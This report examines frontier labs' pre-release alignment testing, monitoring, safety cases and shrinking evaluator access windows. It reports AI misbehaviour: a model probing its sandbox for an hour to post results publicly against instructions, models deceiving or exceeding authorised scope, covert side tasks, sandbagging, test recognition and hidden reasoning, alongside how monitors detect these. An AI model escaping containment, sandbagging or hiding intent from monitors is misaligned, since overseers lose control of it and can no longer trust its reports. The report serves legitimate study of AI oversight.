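# Alignment testing before release and learning from live deployment: can months of testing survive release cycles of weeks?

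## What are alignment testing, internal deployment and live deployment?

Alignment testing examines how an artificial intelligence (AI) model tends to behave: whether it follows the intentions of its developer and user, whether it deceives them, and whether it does only what they authorised. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, do much of this testing before release. People in the field call these companies laboratories, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. After release, a laboratory learns more from how customers use the model, corrects it and applies the lessons to the next one. This is called iterative deployment.

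Testing before release delays a product, leaving customers without it for longer, and a rival may release its own in the meantime. Anthropic chose to accept a delay at the end of 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

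### From training to release

The first stage of training a language model is pre-training. The laboratory feeds the model a very large body of text and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it becomes good at predicting the next word. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 40 gigabytes of internet text. A pre-trained model can continue almost any passage, but the laboratory has not yet trained it to do what a user asks.

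In post-training for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had human trainers write sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and trained the model to imitate them. Trainers then ranked several answers to the same message. OpenAI used those rankings to build a separate reward model, which scores answers, and used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to push the chatbot towards answers with high scores.

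During training, the laboratory saves versions of the model, called checkpoints. Testers can start on an early checkpoint while training continues. This saves time, but the released version may behave differently from the one they tested.

The next stage is internal deployment, in which the laboratory's own staff and systems use the model for practical work, often before anyone outside has it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, has separate rules for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of the document by the Chinese technology site IT之家, points out that the risk rises during internal deployment because staff can let the model reach the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure.

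Laboratories usually give outsiders access to a model in stages. They may start with a few selected customers or researchers and later open the model to everyone, which is called general release. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that GPT-3 and the InstructGPT models both began as private betas. Live deployment covers all use by customers or the public, whether a hundred firms or a hundred million people have access.

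The laboratory can test a model at any point along this path. Pre-deployment testing usually means all testing done before customers or the public get access, including tests on checkpoints and tests run while staff are already using the model. After release, the laboratory can monitor live use and, if something goes wrong, carry out a rollback, which means withdrawing the model or update and restoring an earlier one.

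### What the tests look for

Capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers make it try. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its own risk policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines a model at that level as one that, when suitably equipped, can find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. A laboratory that gets such a result can add safeguards, such as making the public version refuse certain requests. But the result does not show whether Astra would break into a system that nobody had asked it to attack.

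That is a matter for alignment testing, and an incident that OpenAI described in July 2026, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, shows the difference. Staff had an unreleased model work on a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which entrants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told it to post its results only to Slack. The contest's instructions were to submit results to GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox should have blocked the upload, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox, found one and posted the results. The exercise measured a capability, at which the model did well, and revealed the alignment failure only by accident.

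Alignment tests are designed to find such failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a method in which testers build a fixed set of tasks where misbehaviour is possible and count how often it happens. They check whether the model gets round an explicit refusal, hides an obstacle that kept it from finishing the job, exceeds its permissions, or carries out unauthorised requests from other AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools). A known difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves.

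Red-teamers deliberately look for prompts and situations that make the model behave badly, changing their approach as they go rather than using a fixed set of tests. People did this work first, and OpenAI now also uses AI agents for it.

Few of these tests end in a simple pass or fail. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before deciding whether to release. The laboratory usually publishes the results in a system card, a report that accompanies the new model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that the card may give little detail on how testers reached those results.

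Laboratories do most of the testing themselves, but they also bring in external evaluators. Some are government bodies, like the UK AI Security Institute, and others are private organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* of November 2026 lists both private organisations alongside Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will examine whether selected models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this, while Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. These evaluators will work inside the company with access to checkpoints and training data. More usually, an external evaluator gets an access window, which is a set period with the model before release. The time spent on hands-on testing may be shorter than the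 window.

### How iterative deployment began

The idea of learning from release in steps goes back to GPT-2. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but declined to publish it, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released a much smaller version instead, with 124 million parameters. The announcement included no timetable for the larger versions. OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release only in May, as MIT Technology Review recounted that year, and published the next largest version, with 355 million parameters. OpenAI said it wanted to give people time to study each version, discuss its effects on society and assess the consequences before the next one.

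A version with 774 million parameters followed in August. By then OpenAI had four research institutions studying both that model and the unreleased full one. One of them, Cornell University, tested how credible readers found the models' writing. On a ten-point scale, the medium model scored 6.07, the August model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the full version. It also said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not know of every threat. The full model came out on 5 November 2019, and The Next Web covered it that day in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

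Each of these releases was final, since anyone could download the model and keep it. OpenAI changed that in June 2020 with its API, an interface through which customers send text to a model that stays on the company's computers. OpenAI (2020) said it opened the API as a private beta because it could not anticipate every consequence of the technology. The company could now widen access gradually and cut off customers who abused it. The API also earned money, which was the first reason OpenAI listed for this arrangement.

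OpenAI extended the method to the public with ChatGPT, which it released free of charge on 30 November 2022 (HISTORY.com Editors, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025) and described as a "research preview". In a section of the announcement headed "Iterative deployment", OpenAI said it hoped users would report problems it did not yet know about.

By early 2025, learning from deployment had become doctrine at OpenAI. The company had come to expect progress towards human-level AI as a series of steps with no sudden jump, so it believed the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one. OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that, on this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The same document attributed the caution over GPT-2 to the older belief in a sudden jump.

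Miles Brundage, who had worked on the 2019 GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, objected to the new account. He argued that the release was already iterative deployment, with lessons shared at each step, and that nobody had based it on a belief in sudden jumps. He was more worried about the burden of proof, because the new account seemed to him to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone could slow a release, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Brundage was not opposed to iterative deployment itself, and had co-written OpenAI's 2022 account of what it had learned from deployment.

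### Shown safe first, or tested in use

The quarrel over GPT-2 reflects a disagreement about what a laboratory must know before it releases a model. Some people think the laboratory must first show that the model is safe, and Amodei now wants a law that requires something close to this. His proposal, as Mathur describes it in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, would require companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would then run mandatory tests, and regulators could block a release, or even internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". He told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful behaviour before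 anyone has fully dealt with it.

The opposing position is that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will meet in use, so a limited release that is closely watched and easy to reverse is also a test. OpenAI draws this lesson from the long-running model of July 2026. The company's existing tests had missed the model's misbehaviour, which was discovered during limited internal use. OpenAI then paused access, turned the failures into new tests, retrained the model and added monitoring before letting some staff use it again.

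That history is good evidence that tests miss things. It gives weaker support to the view that customers should find what the tests missed, since the users here were the laboratory's own staff, working under monitoring. The demand for proof is also weak because nobody can yet say exactly what the proof would look like. The most developed candidate is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats a full safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

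Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. If a new model differs greatly from the last, experience with the old one reveals less about how the new one will behave, so developers have to rely more on tests before release.

The laboratories claim both to test models before release and to learn from live deployment. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says that the company spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after its training ended, and also that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". Anthropic, whose chief executive wants mandatory testing, kept releasing new models through much of 2026. In September of that year six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a voluntary White House document promising to monitor whether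 their systems follow human intentions and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The disagreement is therefore about how much to test a model before staff use it, how much to test it before customers do, and how much to leave to monitoring afterwards.

Whether months of testing can survive depends partly on whether there is time for a long test. That depends on both the release interval, which is the gap between one release and the next from the same laboratory, and whether anyone protects the time. One way to protect it is a waiting period, a fixed minimum time before a new model may serve a stated purpose. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses newly trained AI to research future models.

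A long test could be much more useful than a short one if some failures appear only after days of continuous work. The extra months add little if testers keep repeating the same scenarios, or if the model detects that every scenario is a test.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued in January 2025 that a model can pose risks before release, because a thief can steal it, an employee can misuse it, and the model itself may act against its developers' wishes during training. METR still considers pre-deployment testing probably necessary, but not sufficient. The NanoGPT upload is a small example of risk before release. No customer had access to that model, and OpenAI withdrew the submission quickly, but other entrants had already seen it and later used its method in their own record attempts.

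## How do laboratories organise testing between training and release?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written policy on when to test a new model and what to do if the results look dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three early policies of this kind. All three developers named conditions for halting development or deployment, and they typically planned tests during training, before deployment and after it. The policies mostly concern what a model can do. Rules about how it tends to behave came later, and the laboratories are still working out many of them.

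### OpenAI's capability thresholds

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two capability thresholds, which the company adopted in April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). A model has High capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open up new ones. OpenAI applies the thresholds to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI development.

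OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a model that reaches the Critical threshold, it needs such safeguards during development as well, even if it never intends to release the model.

The second obligation affected Astra before its release. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI decided that the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI already required monitoring when such models used tools in reinforcement learning and evaluations, and it now required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Many training and testing jobs sat idle until engineers could move them to a more secure environment.

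OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives several groups a say in which safeguards are enough. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company, recommends the type and level of protection. Top management can approve or reject the recommendation, so the advisory group cannot block a release on its own. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

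The 2025 framework has no comparable threshold for misbehaviour. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, did not meet those criteria, and neither did undermining safeguards. OpenAI put both on a list of research topics for which it was still developing tests.

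In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that by August the company was rewriting the document, much of which dated from 2023. The company wanted to bring alignment, monitoring and security together across training and deployment. At the end of September it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. Its blog post of 18 November describes those practices but is not a new edition of the framework.

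### Three stages with a review between them

According to that November account, an OpenAI model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. In each review, OpenAI evaluates the safeguards as well as the model. The company therefore no longer leaves the main decision until a product is nearly ready for customers.

During research, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's alignment, so it relies on containment. It trains frontier models inside sandboxes and virtual machines, on computers cut off from outside networks. It then has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape, or contact AI agents they should be isolated from.

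Since August, OpenAI has also required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, so testers can no longer wait for the finished model. Some of that evidence comes from monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of actions. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A separate system, called Control Room, can stop further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an order, IT之家 reports.

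OpenAI also evaluates monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment. A model that writes "I will cheat here" in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that cheats without stating its intention. A new model could therefore do no worse than its predecessor on a test of misbehaviour and still be riskier to deploy if its misbehaviour is harder to detect.

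During internal deployment, OpenAI relies less on containment and more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring for problems such as attempts to send sensitive data to unauthorised destinations. A mistake in the earlier alignment tests has more serious consequences at this stage.

The account is less definite about who conducts the reviews. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. A reorganisation in July 2026 put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that faster training and much shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate than ever, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He wanted safety work to shape decisions about models and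 launches earlier. The new structure may achieve that, but it also makes one executive responsible for both research progress and objections to it.

Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, reviewed public disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found no named person or team with the power to pause or restrict a model. One named role could approve temporary use before an audit had finished, but no named role could withdraw that approval, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). Someone inside each company may well hold these powers, but it can be hard to tell who from outside.

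External testers influence a release mostly through what they find and publish. According to its account of external testing, OpenAI regularly summarises their pre-deployment evaluations in its system cards and supports longer publications by the testers after a review for confidentiality and accuracy.

### Safety cases for training runs

An ordinary test report lists tests and results and leaves readers to draw conclusions, but in a safety case the developer must argue for a conclusion. The developer starts with a claim, such as "this model will not escape during training", breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to a specific deployment context. The context matters because evidence that a model is safe inside a sealed sandbox does not show that it is safe with access to a customer's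 email.

The Indian Express points out that OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September 2026 cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. That version could therefore delay a training run but did not directly apply to a release.

Under the guidelines, developers should clean up training data so that the model does not earn rewards for cheating, measure how often the model recognises a test, and set a rate above which it cannot progress further. They should also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that assign rewards. If graders could see the reasoning, training might teach the model to leave signs of misbehaviour out of it, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence. OpenAI also recommends keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, so that investigators can trust them after an incident.

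Staff should also record dissent and imagine in advance how a run might go wrong. The research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist must approve the run, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the power to refuse is not confined to one level of management.

OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. A laboratory may have no failure data for a behaviour that first appeared in its latest model, whereas an aircraft engineer can draw on failure rates for parts that have flown for years.

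By November OpenAI was listing safety cases, which had recently been only an aspiration, among the processes it had already introduced, though the cases may be partial. thezvi thinks that even the full list of processes would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up for strategic reasons.

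An argument about alignment might have to establish the four claims that Apollo Research will examine in its assessment inside OpenAI: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Finding no attempts during internal use is weak evidence unless the fourth claim is true, because attempts could have gone undetected.

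Apollo will publish two reports. According to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but cannot demand a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. He welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they lack the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

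In February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped an earlier commitment to slow down or stop if the company could not give enough assurance about the risks, whatever its rivals did. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, included this in a list of complaints, which thezvi reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety, including delaying its model Mythos.

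The new policy depends more on argument and disclosure. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned work and publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on threats, evidence, safeguards and past decisions. Big advances in capability still need approval at several levels, including the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who elect part of the board. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and Anthropic can change it at any time.

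By May, Anthropic had reached version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which changed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A model previously crossed the threshold if it significantly helped people who wanted to make such weapons. It now has to substitute for the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists, which is harder, as thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8*.

In November 2026 Anthropic applied the policy to Claude Mythos 5.2. It also released the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. In one test of the weapons threshold, teams used the model on scientific scenarios, including one about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants in that scenario, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce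 the teams' submissions without the model, while the estimate for submissions made with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed but asked what score would have changed the company's conclusion.

thezvi disagreed with Anthropic about the AI research threshold, which a model crosses if Anthropic observes or expects it to double the pace of the company's AI progress. The system card put Mythos 5.2 below the threshold. thezvi pointed to an estimate of 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28, which left a real chance that the figure was above two. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, that it had met the threshold, based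 on what it expected of future models. Because the estimate and the threshold were both published, an outsider could at least compare them in this case.

Testers sometimes evaluate a different version of a model from the one customers receive. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. Testing a stronger version for dangerous capabilities is cautious, because the results are more likely to overestimate the released model's abilities than to underestimate them. Alignment results from an earlier version don't offer the same safety margin, because later training can introduce bad habits that the earlier version did not have.

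Laboratories also rely on evidence from earlier models when they release new ones. Opus 4.8 appeared six weeks after Opus 4.7, and Anthropic skipped some manual tests because the more capable Mythos already existed. It did not write a new Risk Report either. thezvi accepted the decision but worried about the habit, arguing that a laboratory that holds back one model as too dangerous should not use that model's existence to justify fewer precautions for the next.

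### Inside an alignment assessment

Anthropic's alignment assessments combine several kinds of evidence. In an automated audit, one AI model simulates the tested model's users and tools and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Staff also write targeted scenarios and study records of the model's use within the company. In white-box work, researchers examine and sometimes alter the model's internal activity, for example to find out whether it treats a situation as a test.

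In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic first asked whether the model could deceive its evaluators, to decide how much effort to spend on testing whether it would. In one test, SHADE-Arena, the model is given an ordinary task and a harmful side task that it must carry out undetected. Earlier Claude models tended to reveal the side task by mentioning it in their extended reasoning. Opus 4.6 was much better at avoiding this, but it did worse than earlier models in the test's other two conditions. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic was confident that the lower scores were real, though the system card does not explain why.

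Another test measured whether the model could choose the best moments for rare harmful actions. Anthropic was less confident in the result because it judged that it had not drawn out the model's full ability.

Anthropic looked for sandbagging by having a model search a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for deliberate underperformance and refusals. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots as well as the final one, so the search had some chance of catching a change during training. The method assumes that a sandbagging model will at least sometimes admit it in its reasoning, and Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model never would. thezvi doubts that this will stay true as models improve. His doubt is reasonable because models that can hide their aims are the most important ones to catch.

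Anthropic also checked for messages hidden inside ordinary-looking reasoning. It trained on paraphrases of the model's reasoning and found no loss of performance, which suggests that the model did not depend on information hidden in the exact wording. But the test used math competition problems, where there would be little to hide.

Humans review only a small part of internal model use. Help Net Security reports that automated systems filter the sessions of Anthropic's internal coding agents, and reviewers then read roughly 30 summaries a week. Colleagues may merge a piece of code before its risk score arrives.

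Anthropic presented its alignment conclusion for Mythos 5.2 as a list of changes to an existing argument, assessing which of the argument's numbered claims the new model had weakened. The model's improved abilities weakened parts of two claims, and the model was also better at acting covertly. Anthropic left five other claims unchanged and still judged the overall risk from misalignment to be low, because it thought the rest of the evidence was strong enough. thezvi accepts that frequent releases more or less require this approach, but worries that a laboratory can dismiss each small change and keep repeating an argument after it has stopped being convincing.

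### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's policy has a similar structure to OpenAI's. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without added protection. The company runs early-warning tests and sets alert thresholds so that staff can react before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before external launch.

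Google has also tried to define levels for misalignment, in an approach it calls exploratory. These levels also describe an ability, in this case whether a model can reason about its own situation and act stealthily enough to undermine human control. A model could reach such a level without having any tendency to deceive.

For day-to-day testing, Google combines automated safety evaluations with red-teaming by specialist staff. According to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Google reports content safety separately from advanced capabilities in its documentation for Gemini models. Content safety covers problems such as harmful instructions and abusive text, so an agent can pass those tests and still exceed its permissions halfway through a long job.

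### Which results can stop a release

A capability result can stop a release under rules the laboratory wrote beforehand. At OpenAI, a High capability rating without adequate safeguards is enough to stop one. Staff may still disagree about whether the safeguards are adequate, but they know that the release depends on the answer.

Alignment results can also stop a release, though it is harder to predict when they will. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did worse than its predecessor on tests of deception and of staying within its authorised scope. The previous model served as the standard. This catches a model that gets worse, but a series of models could each match the one before and never become safe enough.

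Alignment thresholds are hard to set partly because people agree less easily on what misalignment looks like than on what a dangerous capability looks like. If a model breaks into a computer system once in testing, it has shown that it can, but one honest answer is little evidence that a model is honest. A useful alignment threshold would need a rate of misbehaviour, a description of the situations in which testers measured it, and a reason to believe that the model behaves the same way elsewhere. OpenAI's September guidelines include a threshold for recognising tests, which is a start, but developers still have to choose the number.

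OpenAI's more recent proposal again sets the first limit by capability. On 30 November Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They would base the limits largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would let developers pass the first limit if they could show that their models remained monitorable. According to the Greek technology site InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The monitorability requirement would at least give evidence about oversight a formal role in deciding whether a developer may pass the first limit.

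### Where existing tests mislead

Anthropic published advice on building safety evaluations on 13 November 2026 and acknowledged the weaknesses of current ones. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests, and "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that results can change with small design choices, such as whether a question is multiple-choice and in what order the answers appear.

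A test may also measure the wrong thing. Many safety tests count how often a model refuses. A model that refused every conversation about suicide would score perfectly on these tests but fail people who needed help. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. It also wants developers to test longer conversations, because people extract dangerous information gradually, and a model that handles the first message well may comply with a harmful request by the fifth.

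Laboratories increasingly use AI models to grade these tests. Anthropic advises checking the graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and recording the test set-up so that others can repeat it. This takes time, especially if experts have to score enough answers to show where an automated grader goes wrong. But laboratories can do much of this work before a new model exists, then reuse the same test for several releases.

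Most of this advice concerns how a model answers people. Alignment testing must also deal with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken behavioural tests as evidence of alignment. The company's methods for measuring this awareness are imperfect. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that a misaligned model might even underperform on purpose to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces.

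Laboratories can respond by making tests more realistic, but this is risky because some evaluations run with the usual safeguards switched off, and a capable model may reach systems outside the test. After its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that gave models internet access, and it added live monitoring to web-search tests that still needed a connection. These precautions protect outsiders, but they probably also make a test easier to recognise, since a model doing real work would often have internet access.

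## How long do testers get, and has the time shrunk?

Realistic tests take time to build, and outside evaluators often have only days. Since September 2024, laboratories and evaluators have disclosed access periods ranging from three days to about four weeks. Press reports contrast this with the six months of testing before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Testers probably have less time now, but the two figures measure different things, and the disclosed periods have not steadily shortened since late 2024.

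### Disclosed access windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists how long testers had access to models, based on system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so some entries may still contain mistakes. The rows below follow that list through GPT-5.5. For GPT-6 Astra, Apollo Research's time comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the other figure comes from NPR's report of a disclosure by SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology. UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, and US CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

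| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Disclosed time | Where disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Invited experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before release; length of access not stated | System card |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | External testing groups | "A number of weeks" | Technical report |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red-teamers | About 2.5 months before release, inferred from dates | System card |
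| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days (12 for the smaller o1-mini) | Evaluator's report |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week of work | Evaluator's report |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | System card |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | System card; evaluator's report |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks of work; access began 4 weeks before release | Evaluator's report |
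| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before release | System card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Evaluator's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | US CAISI | 1 week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | System card |
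| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US CAISI | 1 week | System card |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | System card |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | System card |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days (6 calendar days) | Evaluator's disclosure |

Some of these entries count the days from first access to release, and others count the days the evaluator spent working. For GPT-5, METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. That is four weeks from first access to release but three weeks of evaluation. For o3, the system card and METR's report give different lengths for the same work.

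The dates also show how little time a laboratory has to act on what an evaluator finds. METR finished testing o1-preview three days before its release and first gave OpenAI results on GPT-5 six days before that model's release. Six days may be enough to add a safeguard or decide on a delay, but hardly enough to retrain a model and test it again.

Most of the table concerns capability evaluation. METR had a week with GPT-4.5 and examined its potential to replicate itself dangerously, acquire resources and complete tasks on its own (Longterm Wiki's *METR's GPT-4.5 pre-deployment evaluations*). It had longer with GPT-5 and considered the dangers of automated AI research, models copying themselves out of human control, and strategic sabotage (Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*). SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology. Outsiders therefore spend less time on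 alignment testing than the table suggests, and for many models nobody has disclosed how much.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

The claim that testing time has collapsed comes largely from a *Financial Times* report published shortly before OpenAI released o3. According to the summary in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025), OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. Some testers had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, and one of them called the change reckless because more powerful models needed more caution. People involved told the *Financial Times* that the tests had become less thorough and lacked resources, and blamed OpenAI's wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

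Two of the complaints would remain even if OpenAI had allowed more time. One was about fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on specialised material, such as biological data. Evaluators do this to estimate what a determined group could get the model to do. OpenAI had committed to these tests but had run them only on older, weaker models, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for newer models.

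The other complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then released a later version. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did.

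The answer on checkpoints is partly correct. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI later said that outside assessors of o3 had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. But METR had tested only an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, two months before the newspaper's report. Outside testers who never receive the final model have to trust the company's claim that it is nearly the same as the version they tested.

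The report's "days" also seems inconsistent with METR's o3 evaluation, which lasted at least 15 days. Both can be true, because OpenAI worked with several outside groups and did not have to give them all the same access. METR had the longest window anyone disclosed for o3, but still seemed to consider it short, writing that it had done the work in "only three weeks".

### Is the time really shrinking?

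The claim that testing time has shrunk usually starts from GPT-4's six months, but that figure covers the whole period of testing. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before release, and did not report in its system card how long each of them had the model. Comparing the six months with METR's six days with o1-preview therefore compares one company's entire testing programme with a single evaluator's share of another.

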